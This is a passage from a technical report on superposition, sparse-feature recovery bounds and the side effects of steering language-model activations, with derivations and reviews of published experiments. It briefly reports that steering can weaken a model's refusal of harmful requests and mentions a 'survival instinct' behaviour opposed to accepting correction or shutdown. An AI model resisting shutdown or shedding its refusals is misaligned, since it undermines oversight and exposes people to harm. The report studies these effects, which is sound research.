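Most texts don't activate the most damaging combination of features. A typical-case guarantee fixes the active set first, draws the feature directions at random, and bounds the chance that any readout is off by more than ε. Vompa proves that without noise this chance is at most δ if

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

The requirement grows with k instead of k². In the running example, this allows 26 active features, compared with 3 to 5 in the worst case.

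The derivation follows the Hoeffding inequality, which bounds the chance that a sum of independent terms strays far from its mean. The error in feature i's reading is the sum of z_j⟨a_i, a_j⟩ over the other active features. Each overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative and has variance 1/d. Vompa calculates its moments and shows that, for any λ,

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\langle a_i,a_j\rangle} \le e^{\lambda^2/2d}$$

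With at most k independent terms and values no larger than 1, multiplying these bounds together gives

$$P(\text{error} \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; \exp\Big(-\lambda\varepsilon + \frac{\lambda^2 k}{2d}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = dε/k, where it equals exp(−dε²/2k). Doubling this bound covers negative errors, and multiplying by m covers all the features. Setting 2m·exp(−dε²/2k) equal to δ and solving for d gives the theorem.

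To test how loose these steps are, Vompa ran 40,000 simulated trials for every combination of 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 stored features, 64 to 512 dimensions and nine tolerances from 0.1 to 0.9. The comparison used a slightly tighter version of the formula, which replaces Hoeffding's bound with the tail of a normal distribution. It included only settings with at least 100 failures (a failure rate of at least 0.25%). The predicted and observed rates converged as failures became rarer, so multiplying by the number of features overestimates the failure rate only slightly when failures are rare. With the normal tail, the running example allows 31 active features instead of 26. The simulations use only random directions, so they check the mathematics but provide no evidence about language models.

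The theorem redraws the directions at random, while a trained model has one fixed set. But the theorem still implies that most random sets of directions allow recovery for most texts. For example, if directions and active sets are both random and recovery fails 1% of the time overall, at most one in ten sets of directions can fail on more than a tenth of active sets.

### Signs that add and signs that cancel

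With 26 active features, the two kinds of guarantee describe very different amounts of interference on the same readout. If the signs of the overlaps are random, most of the errors cancel, and a typical reading is off by √26/64, or 0.08. For a given absent feature, the worst set is the 26 features with the largest positive overlaps with it. Those overlaps average about 0.067 and all add up, so the absent feature reads as 1.7. By this original estimate, the worst case is about 22 times as bad as the typical one.

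There are more than 10¹²⁹ sets of 26 features, so this one would practically never come up by chance, but a worst-case guarantee still has to cover it. This requirement also explains the extra factor of k in the dimension. In the typical case, the error bound has to hold for m features on one active set, which contributes a term of ln m. The worst-case bound also has to hold for every active set, and the logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k ln m.

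### Thresholds and the ReLU readout

Many features are either present or absent, so a later layer may need only a correct yes or no, which is easier to recover than an accurate value. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that when features greatly outnumber the d dimensions, the guaranteed error of a linear readout can't be made much smaller than 1/√d. A threshold can still give perfect answers if the total interference stays below the margin.

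Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the readout ReLU(Aᵀx + b), with binary features and one bias per feature. The readout succeeds if its positive outputs are exactly those of the active features. For any given set of directions, biases that work even in the worst case exist if and only if every feature's highest possible reading when absent is below its lowest possible reading when present. The highest reading when absent is the sum of the feature's k largest positive overlaps, and the lowest when present is 1 minus the sum of the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. Checking this condition takes only sorting and adding, unlike checking the null space property.

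The overlap between any two of the three colours is −1/2. With k = 2, the readout is at most 0 for an absent colour and at least 1/2 for a present one, so it distinguishes them. With k = 3, both limits are 0, and the readout can no longer reliably distinguish present colours from absent ones.

For random Gaussian directions, they prove that the largest workable k is at least of order √(d/log m) and at most of order √d. The lower bound is conservative. With d = 4,096, a million features and a 1% chance of failure, their formula guarantees only k = 2, while a new count over all active sets, made for this report using their exact test, guarantees k = 6. Their upper bound is k = 215.

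Equiangular tight frames, the arrangements that meet the Welch bound, do better. All their overlaps have the same size μ. Except in the simplest cases, many overlaps are positive and many are negative, so the test reduces to (2k − 1)μ < 1, and k can be at most about √d/2 when m is much larger than d. In the running example, such a frame would allow 32 active features, but none exists at that size because 1/μ would have to be an odd integer and it is 64.1.

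The absence of a log m term is consistent with the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, because equiangular frames contain at most about d² vectors. Up to that number, log(m/k) and log k are of the same order, so they cancel.

The worst-case theorem can be pessimistic. In one illustration, an equiangular frame with overlaps of 1/7 stores 50 features in 25 dimensions. The theorem allows 3 active features, but in the plotted example 6 are active and a threshold of 6/7 still picks out exactly the right ones.

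The typical-case theorem keeps the directions fixed and activates each feature independently with probability k/m. For nearly tight frames with low coherence, recovery succeeds with high probability for k up to order d/log m. In the running example, the coherence condition requires overlaps below 0.039, but the largest overlap between random directions is about 0.116, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them. If the overlaps were at the Welch bound, the theorem would allow 16 active features.

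### Sufficient conditions and true limits

Shi and colleagues observe that bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, feature distributions or permitted errors. The table applies the theorems to one case: d = 4,096, m = 1,000,000, ε = 1/2 and a 1% failure probability for theorems that include one. The figures were calculated for this report from the published formulas.

| Result | Readout | Active sets covered | Largest k | Status |
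|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | any | all | 2,048 | limit for exact recovery of arbitrary values |
| Classical compressed sensing | ℓ1 minimisation | all | about 545 | order of magnitude, constant set to 1 |
| Garg and colleagues | linear | all | 3 | sufficient; 5 with a finer count |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, Gaussian directions | ReLU | all | 2 | sufficient; 6 with a finer count |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, equiangular frame | ReLU | all | 32 | exact, but no such frame exists here |
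| Vompa | linear | one given set | 26 | sufficient |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues, random active sets | ReLU | nearly all | 16 | sufficient, only at the Welch bound |
| Li and colleagues | threshold at 1/2 | nearly all | about 37 | limit for random directions as m and k grow |

A sufficient condition leaves open whether a model could do better. Vompa's formula is one, but it turns out to be close to the best possible for random directions. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, prove sharp thresholds for reading binary features from random Gaussian directions when the active set is random too. Slightly more dimensions than the threshold make every output correct with probability approaching 1, and slightly fewer make that probability approach 0. Their theorem covers readouts that combine several features. Setting the number of features to one and the cut-off to 1/2 gives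 a threshold of

$$d \approx 8k\ln(m-k)$$

This has the same leading term as Vompa's formula at ε = 1/2. It puts the limit at about 37 active features, or 45 with Li and colleagues' correction for finite sizes.

The limit also depends on the cut-off. Absent features vastly outnumber present ones, so their largest error is bigger, and a cut-off above 1/2 leaves more margin for that error. By the same formulas, raising the cut-off to about 0.65 increases the limit from 37 to 62. Detecting that two particular features are both active is harder. If a single layer has to do this for every pair, with the cut-off midway between the readings for one and two active features, the limit falls to about 17.

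The Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders targeted 10 to 150 active latents. The worst-case figures for random directions are below this range, the typical-case figures are in its lower part, and the rough ℓ1 figure is well above it. If language models also have a number of active features in this range, they can't be relying on both random directions and linear readouts that are correct for every feature on every text.

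They may not need such reliability. Under all these theorems, a single wrong reading among a million is a failure. With 100 active features and random directions, about 700 absent features would read above 1/2, as many as with a steering vector at strength 10. This fails the standard of every linear-readout theorem in the table, even though more than 99.9% of the absent features still read correctly.

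The random-sign assumption is the weaker point in applying these results to language models. Related features tend to be active together and to overlap, by as much as 0.3 for many of the semantic scales that Kozlowski and colleagues measured. If two active features each overlap with an absent one by 0.3 in the same direction, the absent feature's reading is 0.6. The typical-case formula would allow 26 active features at this size, but here two are enough to cause an error.

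## How many behaviours the guarantees allow to be steered at once

The recovery theorems give conditions under which a layer can read its active features correctly. They do not cover steering, and none of the works they come from derives a limit on how many behaviours an operator can steer at once. The derivation below is original to this report, so its premises need as much scrutiny as its result.

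The derivation treats steering one behaviour as activating one more feature, with value c. An activation with 15 natural features and two steered ones is then equivalent to the activation of a text with 17 active features, two of them unusually strong. The derivation also assumes that later layers read each feature with a single inner product and work normally as long as every error stays below ε. Finally, it assumes that feature directions are spread as evenly as random ones and that each steering vector points exactly along its target.

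### A budget of squared strengths

On the way to the typical-case theorem, Vompa bounds the chance of a large error in feature i's reading in a form that still contains the individual feature values:

$$P(|\text{error}_i| \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; 2\exp\Big(-\lambda\varepsilon + \frac{\lambda^2 Q}{2d}\Big), \qquad Q = \sum_{j} z_j^2 + \sum_{l=1}^{s} c_l^2$$

The first sum in Q covers the natural features and the second covers the s steered ones. Vompa goes on to assume that no value exceeds 1, which allows the number of active features to replace Q. Steering strengths often exceed 1, so the derivation has to keep Q. The remaining steps of the proof carry over with Q in place of k and give

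$$\sum_{j} z_j^2 + \sum_{l=1}^{s} c_l^2 \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2 d}{2\ln(2m/\delta)}$$

The right-hand side limits the sum of the squared strengths of all active features, both natural and steered. For d = 4,096, m = 1,000,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 26.8. If 15 features are naturally active at strength 1, they contribute 15 and leave 11.8 for steering. That is enough for 11 behaviours at strength 1, two at strength 2 or one at strength 3. A single behaviour at strength 4 would add 16 and exceed the limit.

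The strengths are squared because errors with random signs partly cancel, so their variances add instead of their sizes. Doubling the strength of one vector therefore uses as much of the budget as adding three more vectors at the original strength. When the budget is fully used, a typical reading is off by 0.08, about a sixth of the tolerance. The margin has to be wide because a million readings must all be right at once.

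Raising an active feature uses more of the budget than raising an absent one by the same amount. Raising a feature from 1 to 2 increases its square from 1 to 4, which uses 3 units, compared with 1 unit for raising it from 0 to 1. Switching off a feature at 1 frees one unit.

The budget grows in proportion to the width d and to the square of the tolerance. Each table cell gives the budget and, in brackets, the number of behaviours at strength 2 that fit beside 15 natural features.

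| Width d | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (GPT-2-XL) | 2.6 (0) | 10.5 (0) | 23.5 (2) |
| 4,096 | 6.7 (0) | 26.8 (2) | 60.3 (11) |
| 5,376 (Gemma 3 27B) | 8.8 (0) | 35.2 (5) | 79.1 (16) |
| 8,192 | 13.4 (0) | 53.6 (9) | 120.5 (26) |
| 16,384 | 26.8 (2) | 107.1 (23) | 241.1 (56) |

The tolerance matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it for a real model. The number of stored features matters less. Increasing it from a million to a billion lowers the budget in the main example from 26.8 to 19.7, which allows four behaviours at strength 1.

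The result is more sensitive to the number of naturally active features. A text with 27 of them uses up the budget before any steering. The Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders targeted 10 to 150 active latents, so a figure of 15 is near the favourable end. One could instead argue that training has already adapted the later layers to natural interference, so only the disturbance added by steering should count. The whole budget of 26.8 would then be available, enough for 26 behaviours at strength 1, six at strength 2 or one at strength 5.

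### The worst case fails before steering begins

A worst-case guarantee has to allow for errors that all have the same sign, so sizes add instead of squares. If μ is the coherence, the argument that Garg and colleagues use for their upper bound carries over to

$$\mu\Big(\sum_{j} |z_j| + \sum_{l=1}^{s} |c_l|\Big) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

With random directions and the coherence of 0.116 from the running example, the sizes may add up to at most 4.3. The 15 natural features already exceed this total. Exceeding the bound can cause real errors here, since the worst 15 features make an absent feature read about 1.0, by the same estimate that gave a false reading of 1.7 for the worst 26.

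If the arrangement met the Welch bound, the sizes could add up to 32, which would allow 17 behaviours at strength 1 or four at strength 4. No arrangement of this size meets the bound exactly.

A model with random directions and linear readouts therefore has no worst-case guarantee that steering could break. The typical-case condition applies instead, provided that the steered features are not a combination that causes unusually high interference.

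### Fixing chosen readouts exactly

Linear algebra gives a much larger count if the operator knows the readout directions and cares about only some of them. Suppose the aim is to change s readouts by chosen amounts and leave p others exactly as they were. The steering vector v then has to satisfy

$$\langle b_i, v\rangle = c_i \ \text{ for the } s \text{ steered features}, \qquad \langle b_j, v\rangle = 0 \ \text{ for the } p \text{ protected ones}$$

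These are s + p linear equations in d unknowns. They have a solution for every choice of strengths if the readout directions are linearly independent, which is possible only if s + p ≤ d. *Intrinsic-Extrinsic Coupling in Learning Dynamics* (2026) applies the same algebra to a different problem, in which an update must change one set of outputs and leave another unchanged. It finds the same limit on the total number of constraints and uses the shortest solution.

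With d = 4,096, one steering vector could in principle set 96 behaviours exactly and hold 4,000 other readouts fixed. It could never hold all the others fixed, because a million readout directions span the whole space and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them.

In the example of three colours in a plane, an operator can choose a vector that raises red by 1 and leaves green unchanged, but blue, which this choice does not constrain, then falls by 1 instead of the usual 1/2.

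In high dimensions the cost is smaller at first. For random readout directions, the squared length of the shortest solution is approximately

$$\|v\|^2 \approx \frac{\sum_l c_l^2}{1-(s+p)/d}$$

This length determines how much the vector disturbs the unprotected features, so it replaces the squared strengths in the budget. In the example, protecting 2,048 readouts doubles the amount of the budget used. Without protection, one behaviour at strength 3 uses 9 of the available 11.8, and the operator could protect about 970 readouts before it used the full amount.

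Some steering methods already use such constraints. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) removes the components of a steering vector that would most disrupt the model's attention. The vector keeps most of its length and over 95% of its effect, as the formula predicts when the protected directions are few and unrelated to the target. *AlphaSteer* (2025) protects inputs instead of readouts, using a transformation that makes the steering term zero for a chosen set of harmless activations.

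*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation within a two-dimensional plane and argues that this leaves "the remaining basis vectors unaffected". This is true of the d − 2 perpendicular directions outside the plane, but a million features cannot all lie along those directions. A typical random feature has a component of about 0.02 in the plane, and moving the activation a given distance by rotation disturbs such features as much as adding a vector of that length would.

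### Readable features and controllable behaviour

One objection to the whole derivation is that recovering a feature is not the same as controlling a behaviour, and the best direction for reading a feature may not be the best for steering it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions in three models, ranging from the difference of means to a version corrected for how activations vary within each class. They held the side effect on unrelated text constant, so that no direction could do better just by being applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading was never the best for steering at the main layer they studied, and steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means.

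Sadeghi and Becker's finding fits the distinction between feature directions and readout directions. In the earlier example, the cat direction is (1, 0), the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the cat readout is (1, −0.75). Adding (1, 0) raises the cat reading by 1 and does not change the happy reading. The shortest vector that raises the cat reading by 1 is (0.64, −0.48), which points along the cat readout and lowers the happy reading by 0.6. The finding counts against using a good readout as a steering vector, but it does not contradict the budget, which assumes that operators steer along feature directions.

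A harder problem is that a model may not use everything researchers can read from its activations. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that a readable direction may have no causal effect on the model's outputs. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case from theoretical work, in which a linear readout of a suitable random network can detect whether any two input features are both present, even though the network was never trained to use that information.

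The budget therefore limits only side effects and can't show that steering will succeed. Untargeted behaviour should stay normal if every reading stays within tolerance and later layers depend only on those readings. It may also stay normal when some readings go out of tolerance, because later layers may not use those features on that text.

### How strict the condition needs to be

The condition is sufficient, so exceeding the budget does not guarantee failure. Shi and colleagues similarly note that a failed coherence test doesn't rule out accurate recovery by other means. For random directions, though, the sharp threshold from Li and colleagues, extended here to unequal strengths, raises the budget only from 26.8 to about 37.

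Relaxing the standard makes a larger difference. A task such as arithmetic probably does not depend on all million features. If only 1,000 features matter, the logarithm shrinks and the budget rises to 41.9. If the model can tolerate errors in one feature in a thousand, a normal approximation gives a budget of 94.6. The table shows how many behaviours would fit beside 15 natural features.

| Requirement | Budget | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 |
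|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All million readings correct, proven bound | 26.8 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All million readings correct, sharp threshold | 37 | 22 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 relevant readings correct | 41.9 | 26 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 99.9% of readings correct | 94.6 | 79 | 19 | 8 | 4 |

At strength 1, the number of behaviours that can be steered at once varies by a factor of seven depending on the requirement chosen. Even under the most lenient requirement, a single behaviour at strength 9 uses 81 units, which exceeds the limit.

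Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, offer a way to count some features more than others. They define the damage done by a change Δ to the activation as the average squared shift along all non-target feature directions f, each with a weight w(f) for its importance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(f)\langle f, \Delta\rangle^2\big] = \Delta^{\top}\Sigma_w\,\Delta, \qquad \Sigma_w = \mathbb{E}\big[w(f)\,f f^{\top}\big]$$

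If features matter equally and point evenly in all directions, Σ_w is a multiple of the identity, and the damage depends only on the length of Δ. This is why the budget can use squared strengths alone. Rotating the activation straight towards the target is then provably the least damaging way to reach a given alignment with it at fixed length. A more elaborate method can reduce the average damage only if some features matter more than others or the directions are uneven.

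Features of equal importance can still form clusters, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that steering towards a cluster disturbs many features at once. The budget underestimates this disturbance. If a feature overlaps with the target by 0.3, as some of Kozlowski and colleagues' semantic scales do, a single vector at strength 1.7 moves it by about 0.5. Five vectors at strength 1 also move a feature by 0.5 if it overlaps with each of their targets by 0.1 and the overlaps have the same sign.

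### What later layers do with errors

The assumption that only errors above ε are harmful describes a layer that rounds. A ReLU with a negative bias does something similar for absent features, but it also weakens features that are present. Shi and colleagues review networks that mathematicians have built by hand for features that are either on or off. One construction alternates computing layers with layers that clean up the representation. Another, for at most two active features, can pass results through any number of steps without accumulating errors. These constructions show that error correction is possible, but training is not guaranteed to find anything like them.

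Rounding makes errors worse once they exceed the tolerance. A vector at strength 10 pushes about 700 absent features above 0.5. A layer that rounded these up would pass them on as fully active, and they would count as 700 units against a limit of 26.8. Side effects might then stay negligible up to a certain strength and increase abruptly beyond it.

Later layers also combine features. If a layer has to detect every pair of active features, the limit drops to about 17, which allows two steered features at strength 1 beside the 15 natural ones.

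If a model read its features with a more powerful decoder, such as ℓ1 minimisation, it would be sensitive to the number of steered behaviours but not to their strength, because ℓ1 minimisation recovers sparse features exactly whatever their size. Compressed sensing gives a rough limit of 545 active features, which would leave room for about 530 behaviours at any strength. This holds only if the steering vectors are clean, because a stray component made of many small features is not sparse and acts as noise.

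The budget leaves out normalisation, which reduces the readings of active features. If an activation consists only of 15 nearly perpendicular features at size 1, adding 11 behaviours at strength 1 reduces each natural feature's reading to about 76% of its former value. Active features thus lose 0.24, almost half of their tolerance, before any interference from overlap. Interference on the readings of absent features shrinks by the same factor.

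### Behaviours that share features or use many

Counting one feature per behaviour is a simplification too. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training. However, several distinct directions work about equally well, and together they don't cover everything refusal means in other contexts.

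When several features steer a behaviour, the amount of the budget used depends on how they combine. If four features must each rise by the full strength c, they use 4c². If later layers add the features' readings, raising each by c/4 is enough, which uses c²/4. A behaviour that needs a total strength of 4 uses 16 through one feature, which exceeds the example budget. Spread over four features at strength 1, it uses 4, and two such behaviours fit.

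Different behaviours can also share a feature. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the vectors for five personality traits all mainly increased the model's autonomy and decreased its deference. When vectors point the same way, their strengths add before squaring. Five vectors at strength 1 along a single axis cost 25 instead of 5, and only three would fit in the remaining 11.8. For s vectors of strength c with a cosine of r between each pair, the cost is

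$$s\,c^2\big(1+(s-1)r\big)$$

At r = 0.3, five behaviours fit at strength 1, compared with 11 when the vectors are unrelated.

Contaminated steering vectors, which Bhattarai and Alhanai studied, also reduce the number of behaviours that can be steered at once. If a vector has a cosine of 0.7 with its true target, about half of its squared length lies outside the target direction. Producing strength 1 along the target then takes a squared length of about 2, so five behaviours fit instead of 11. This assumes that the off-target half spreads over many unrelated features. If it consists mainly of one wrong feature, the vector steers that feature too, and no interference limit describes the result.

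### Predictions that measurements can check

At low strength, side effects should be small and scattered, so no single unrelated ability should suffer much. About as many readouts should move up as down, and in the running example none should move by more than about 0.08 at strength 1. If overlap causes these shifts, the readouts with the most overlap should shift most, and c⟨b_i, v⟩ should predict the size and sign of each shift before the model runs.

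Adding s independent vectors of equal strength c to the activations of a model of width d changes a typical readout by c√(s/d). Steering four behaviours should therefore disturb it twice as much as steering one, and quadrupling the width at a fixed strength should halve the disturbance. Other causes of side effects follow different patterns. The table gives the expected change in a readout error. Its normalisation column assumes that the added vectors are much shorter than the activation.

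| Change to the experiment | Chance overlap | Related or contaminated directions | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the strength | doubles | doubles | about quadruples |
| Steer four behaviours instead of one | doubles | up to quadruples | about quadruples |
| Quadruple the width | halves | little change | little change |

An experiment can therefore distinguish chance overlap from related or contaminated directions by varying the number of vectors or the model's width, but not by varying steering strength alone. Side effects that grew in proportion to the number of vectors, or stayed the same in wider models, would be evidence against chance overlap as the main cause.

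Most experiments measure benchmark scores instead of individual readouts, and scores may change differently as vectors are added. Small shifts with random signs should have little average effect on a score, because some help and others hurt. If the unsteered model is close to its best performance, the average loss should grow roughly in proportion to the total squared strength. Quadrupling the number of vectors would then quadruple the loss in score but only double the typical readout error.

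Absolute numbers such as 11 behaviours are harder to test because they depend on an unknown tolerance and on steering strengths measured relative to a normally active feature, which experimenters seldom report. Comparing different strengths and numbers of the same vectors within one model avoids both problems.

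## Measured side effects of steering one behaviour

Most steering experiments compare a model's scores with and without the vector on measures such as exam accuracy, fluency, or how often it agrees with the user. A score can fall because the vector disturbed other features or because the steered behaviour itself lowers it. If a model mentions wine in every answer, its answer to a question about car repair will seem less relevant even if no other feature has changed.

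### Losses in general ability

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of 500 target concepts, they collected 72 pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. They tracked eleven side effects. Four covered knowledge (MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects), mathematics, language understanding and truthfulness. Three covered the text's fluency, relevance to the instruction and compliance with formatting rules. The other four covered social bias and refusal. The researchers expressed each change as a fraction of the measure's range and averaged the eleven, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

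No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than a written prompt without causing larger composite side effects. A-PSR, the method with the strongest results, trains vectors for every layer and lets their strength vary between tokens. On the larger model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12. The comparison with the prompt hardly depends on the composite's equal weighting of its eleven measures. In more than 99.8% of a million random weightings, no other method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. That share fell to about 90% when the weightings put nearly all the weight on a few measures.

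The table shows some results for Gemma-2-9B on English instructions, using 50 of the concepts. All three scales run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
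| Difference between random halves of the examples | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The fixed prompt adds no vector, yet it reduces relevance more than either steering method. It tells the model to bring in the concept even where it makes no sense, so the loss comes largely from the model following the instruction. The side effects of the difference of means are harder to justify, because it reduces relevance nearly as much for a third of the gain and also reduces fluency somewhat.

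The vector from random halves did almost no harm, but this may be because it was shorter than the real vectors. A difference between random halves tends to be shorter than a real difference of means unless it is rescaled. If the lengths were equal, the result would be evidence against chance overlap as the main cause of damage, since a random direction should disturb about as many features as any other.

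*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) set limits on accuracy loss and measured how much steering was possible within them. The study used difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best and tried strengths from −2 to 2. Raj accepted a strength only if accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, of science and everyday reasoning, fell by no more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, Raj applied the limit to the lower end of the confidence interval. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions.

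Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases. With a budget of 1 point, steering was possible in 24 cases, and 9 of those both kept the behavioural effect and stayed within the budget on new questions. With 3 points, steering was possible in 55 cases and 40 met both conditions. With 5 points, it was possible in all 56 and 43 met both. The average behavioural effect was stable, at 12.5 percentage points when Raj selected the settings and 12.4 on new data.

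The poor result at 1 point may be due more to statistical uncertainty than to damage from steering, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 6% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the margin of error is more than one point, so the setting fails.

Settings that stayed within the 3-point budget still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10.2 percentage points on average and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. The GSM8K figure is rough because every case used the same 64 problems, and only 14 of the 56 cases individually showed a clear decline.

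### Why some losses are mild and others severe

The results differ partly because the studies chose steering strengths differently. Raj's procedure rejected every strength that caused large multiple-choice losses, so the reported losses are small. Yang and colleagues chose the strength with the best balance of concept expression, relevance and fluency, without limiting losses in knowledge or mathematics.

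Another factor is the steering strength relative to the activation. Raj measured it as the ratio ρ above, using the typical activation length at each layer. Across all settings, ρ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the loss on Wikipedia text and 0.57 with the loss on mathematics problems.

The side effects also depend on the kind of test. A multiple-choice question needs one answer letter, whereas a mathematics problem needs a whole solution, with the vector added at every token. If steering gave each of ten steps an extra 1% chance of going wrong, almost 10% of the previously correct solutions would fail. This could explain how the same vector can lower the score by three points or less on one test and by ten on another.

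The number of steered tokens can be reduced. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty or compassion while a system prompt told the models to be evasive or dismissive. One method added the same vector to every token. The other two first measured each activation along the steering direction and left it alone if it was already on the right side of a threshold m. If its reading r was below m, one method moved it to a fixed target value, and the other shifted it by

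$$2c\,(m - r)$$

With c = 1, this reflects the activation across the threshold, so a token just below it barely moves.

All three methods restored much of the lost honesty in Llama, with honesty scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100 and coherence scores of 87 to 89. But adding the vector everywhere lowered scores the most on MMLU and two tests of chat quality, and it made the models repeat themselves more in long conversations. The reflecting method preserved ability best. The fixed-target method came close, losing ability only when it steered Llama towards honesty. Adding strong compassion vectors to every token badly damaged coherence when they were added beyond layer 30 of Llama's 80 layers.

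Side effects also vary with the language of the text. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with the difference of means produced the target concept as strongly as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. The shifts in linear readouts are the same in every language, so the extra damage probably comes from later layers that tolerate less error in languages the model handles less well. If so, the tolerance ε varies by language even within one model.

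### Changes in other behaviours

Steering can change a model's manner or opinions without changing its exam scores. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) examines such changes in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers steered refusal, two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, then tested the models on 18 datasets covering these behaviours as well as reasoning, truthfulness, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy. Three of their five steering methods add a vector to the activation, and the other two remove or reset its component along a direction.

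Entanglement measures unintended changes as the root mean square change over all datasets outside the target group, so improvements count as much as losses. Reasoning changed by less than 2% whichever behaviour was steered. Social behaviours and moral or political judgement changed by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. In individual cases, social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

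Some side effects had no consistent direction. Vectors meant to stop models from contradicting the text they were given moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across all hallucination steering, the political shifts ranged from 28% leftward to 25% rightward. A vector against one kind of bias sometimes increased the other kind. A side effect found in one model may therefore not appear in another, or may appear in the opposite direction.

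Reasoning changed little partly because Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount, as measured by KL divergence, which increases with the difference between two probability distributions. Without this filter, steering worked better for refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only prompts that resembled the target kind recovered most of the benefit with less entanglement, except for bias, where the detector flagged too many ordinary prompts.

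Siu and colleagues propose superposition as the simplest explanation for entanglement but stress that they have not tested it. It is not obvious why chance overlap alone would affect sycophancy but not reasoning in three different models. The pattern may partly reflect how the behaviours are tested. The reasoning questions have fixed answers, while a language model judges the social behaviours from free text, where a slight change of tone can alter the verdict.

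In Raj's experiment, steering one of the seven behaviours with vectors a fifth as long as the activation changed the probability of another by an average of 3.6 percentage points at a depth of about 42%. The average was 0.6 to 1.6 points at the six other depths tested. Most of the chosen settings for the Llama and Mistral models were close to the 42% depth, and the settings across all four models changed their own targets by 12.4 points. Other behaviours therefore moved about 30% as much as the target, whereas a typical chance overlap in 4,096 dimensions would give 1.6%. The 30% figure is approximate because the two experiments used different strengths, but it would have to be nearly twenty times too high to match chance. A more likely explanation is that the behaviours are related. Survival instinct, for example, is close to the opposite of accepting correction or shutdown.

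### Why the target follows an S-curve

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives the effect of strength in a simplified language model. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly, and the steering vector is a difference of means added just before the output. Under these assumptions, steering at strength c changes the probability of token z from p(z) to

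$$p_c(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{cM(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{cM(z')}}$$

M(z), the token's log-odds, is its average log-probability after texts with the target concept minus its average log-probability after texts without it. A positive value means the concept makes the token more likely.

If every target token has M = 1 and every other token has M = 0, each unit of steering strength multiplies the odds of producing a target token by e. The log-odds therefore rise linearly with strength, but the probability follows an S-curve. It rises slowly at first if target tokens are rare, because multiplying small odds adds little probability. It rises fastest around 50% and levels off as it nears 100%.

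As steering strength increases, the logarithm of a token's probability changes at a rate equal to its M minus the average M of the model's output. Steering raises this average, so when M takes more than two values, a token with an intermediate M rises in probability at first, peaks when the average reaches its M, and then declines. Tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it. Concepts whose tokens have the lowest log-odds decline throughout. Concepts with neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds approach zero probability at extreme strengths in either direction, so a related concept can become more common at moderate strength and vanish at high strength.

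Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, rises for small c by

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \frac{c^2}{2}\,\operatorname{Var}(M)$$

where the variance is over the tokens the unsteered model would produce, averaged over texts. There is no term proportional to c because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum, where a small step in any direction costs almost nothing. In this model the KL divergence that Siu and colleagues limited is the same quantity, so their filter works as a cap on the square of the strength.

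This loss can occur without interference. In the example with two values of M, cross-entropy rises even though the relative probabilities of all non-target tokens do not change. The following calculation, which is original to this report, assumes that target tokens make up 1% of ordinary text.

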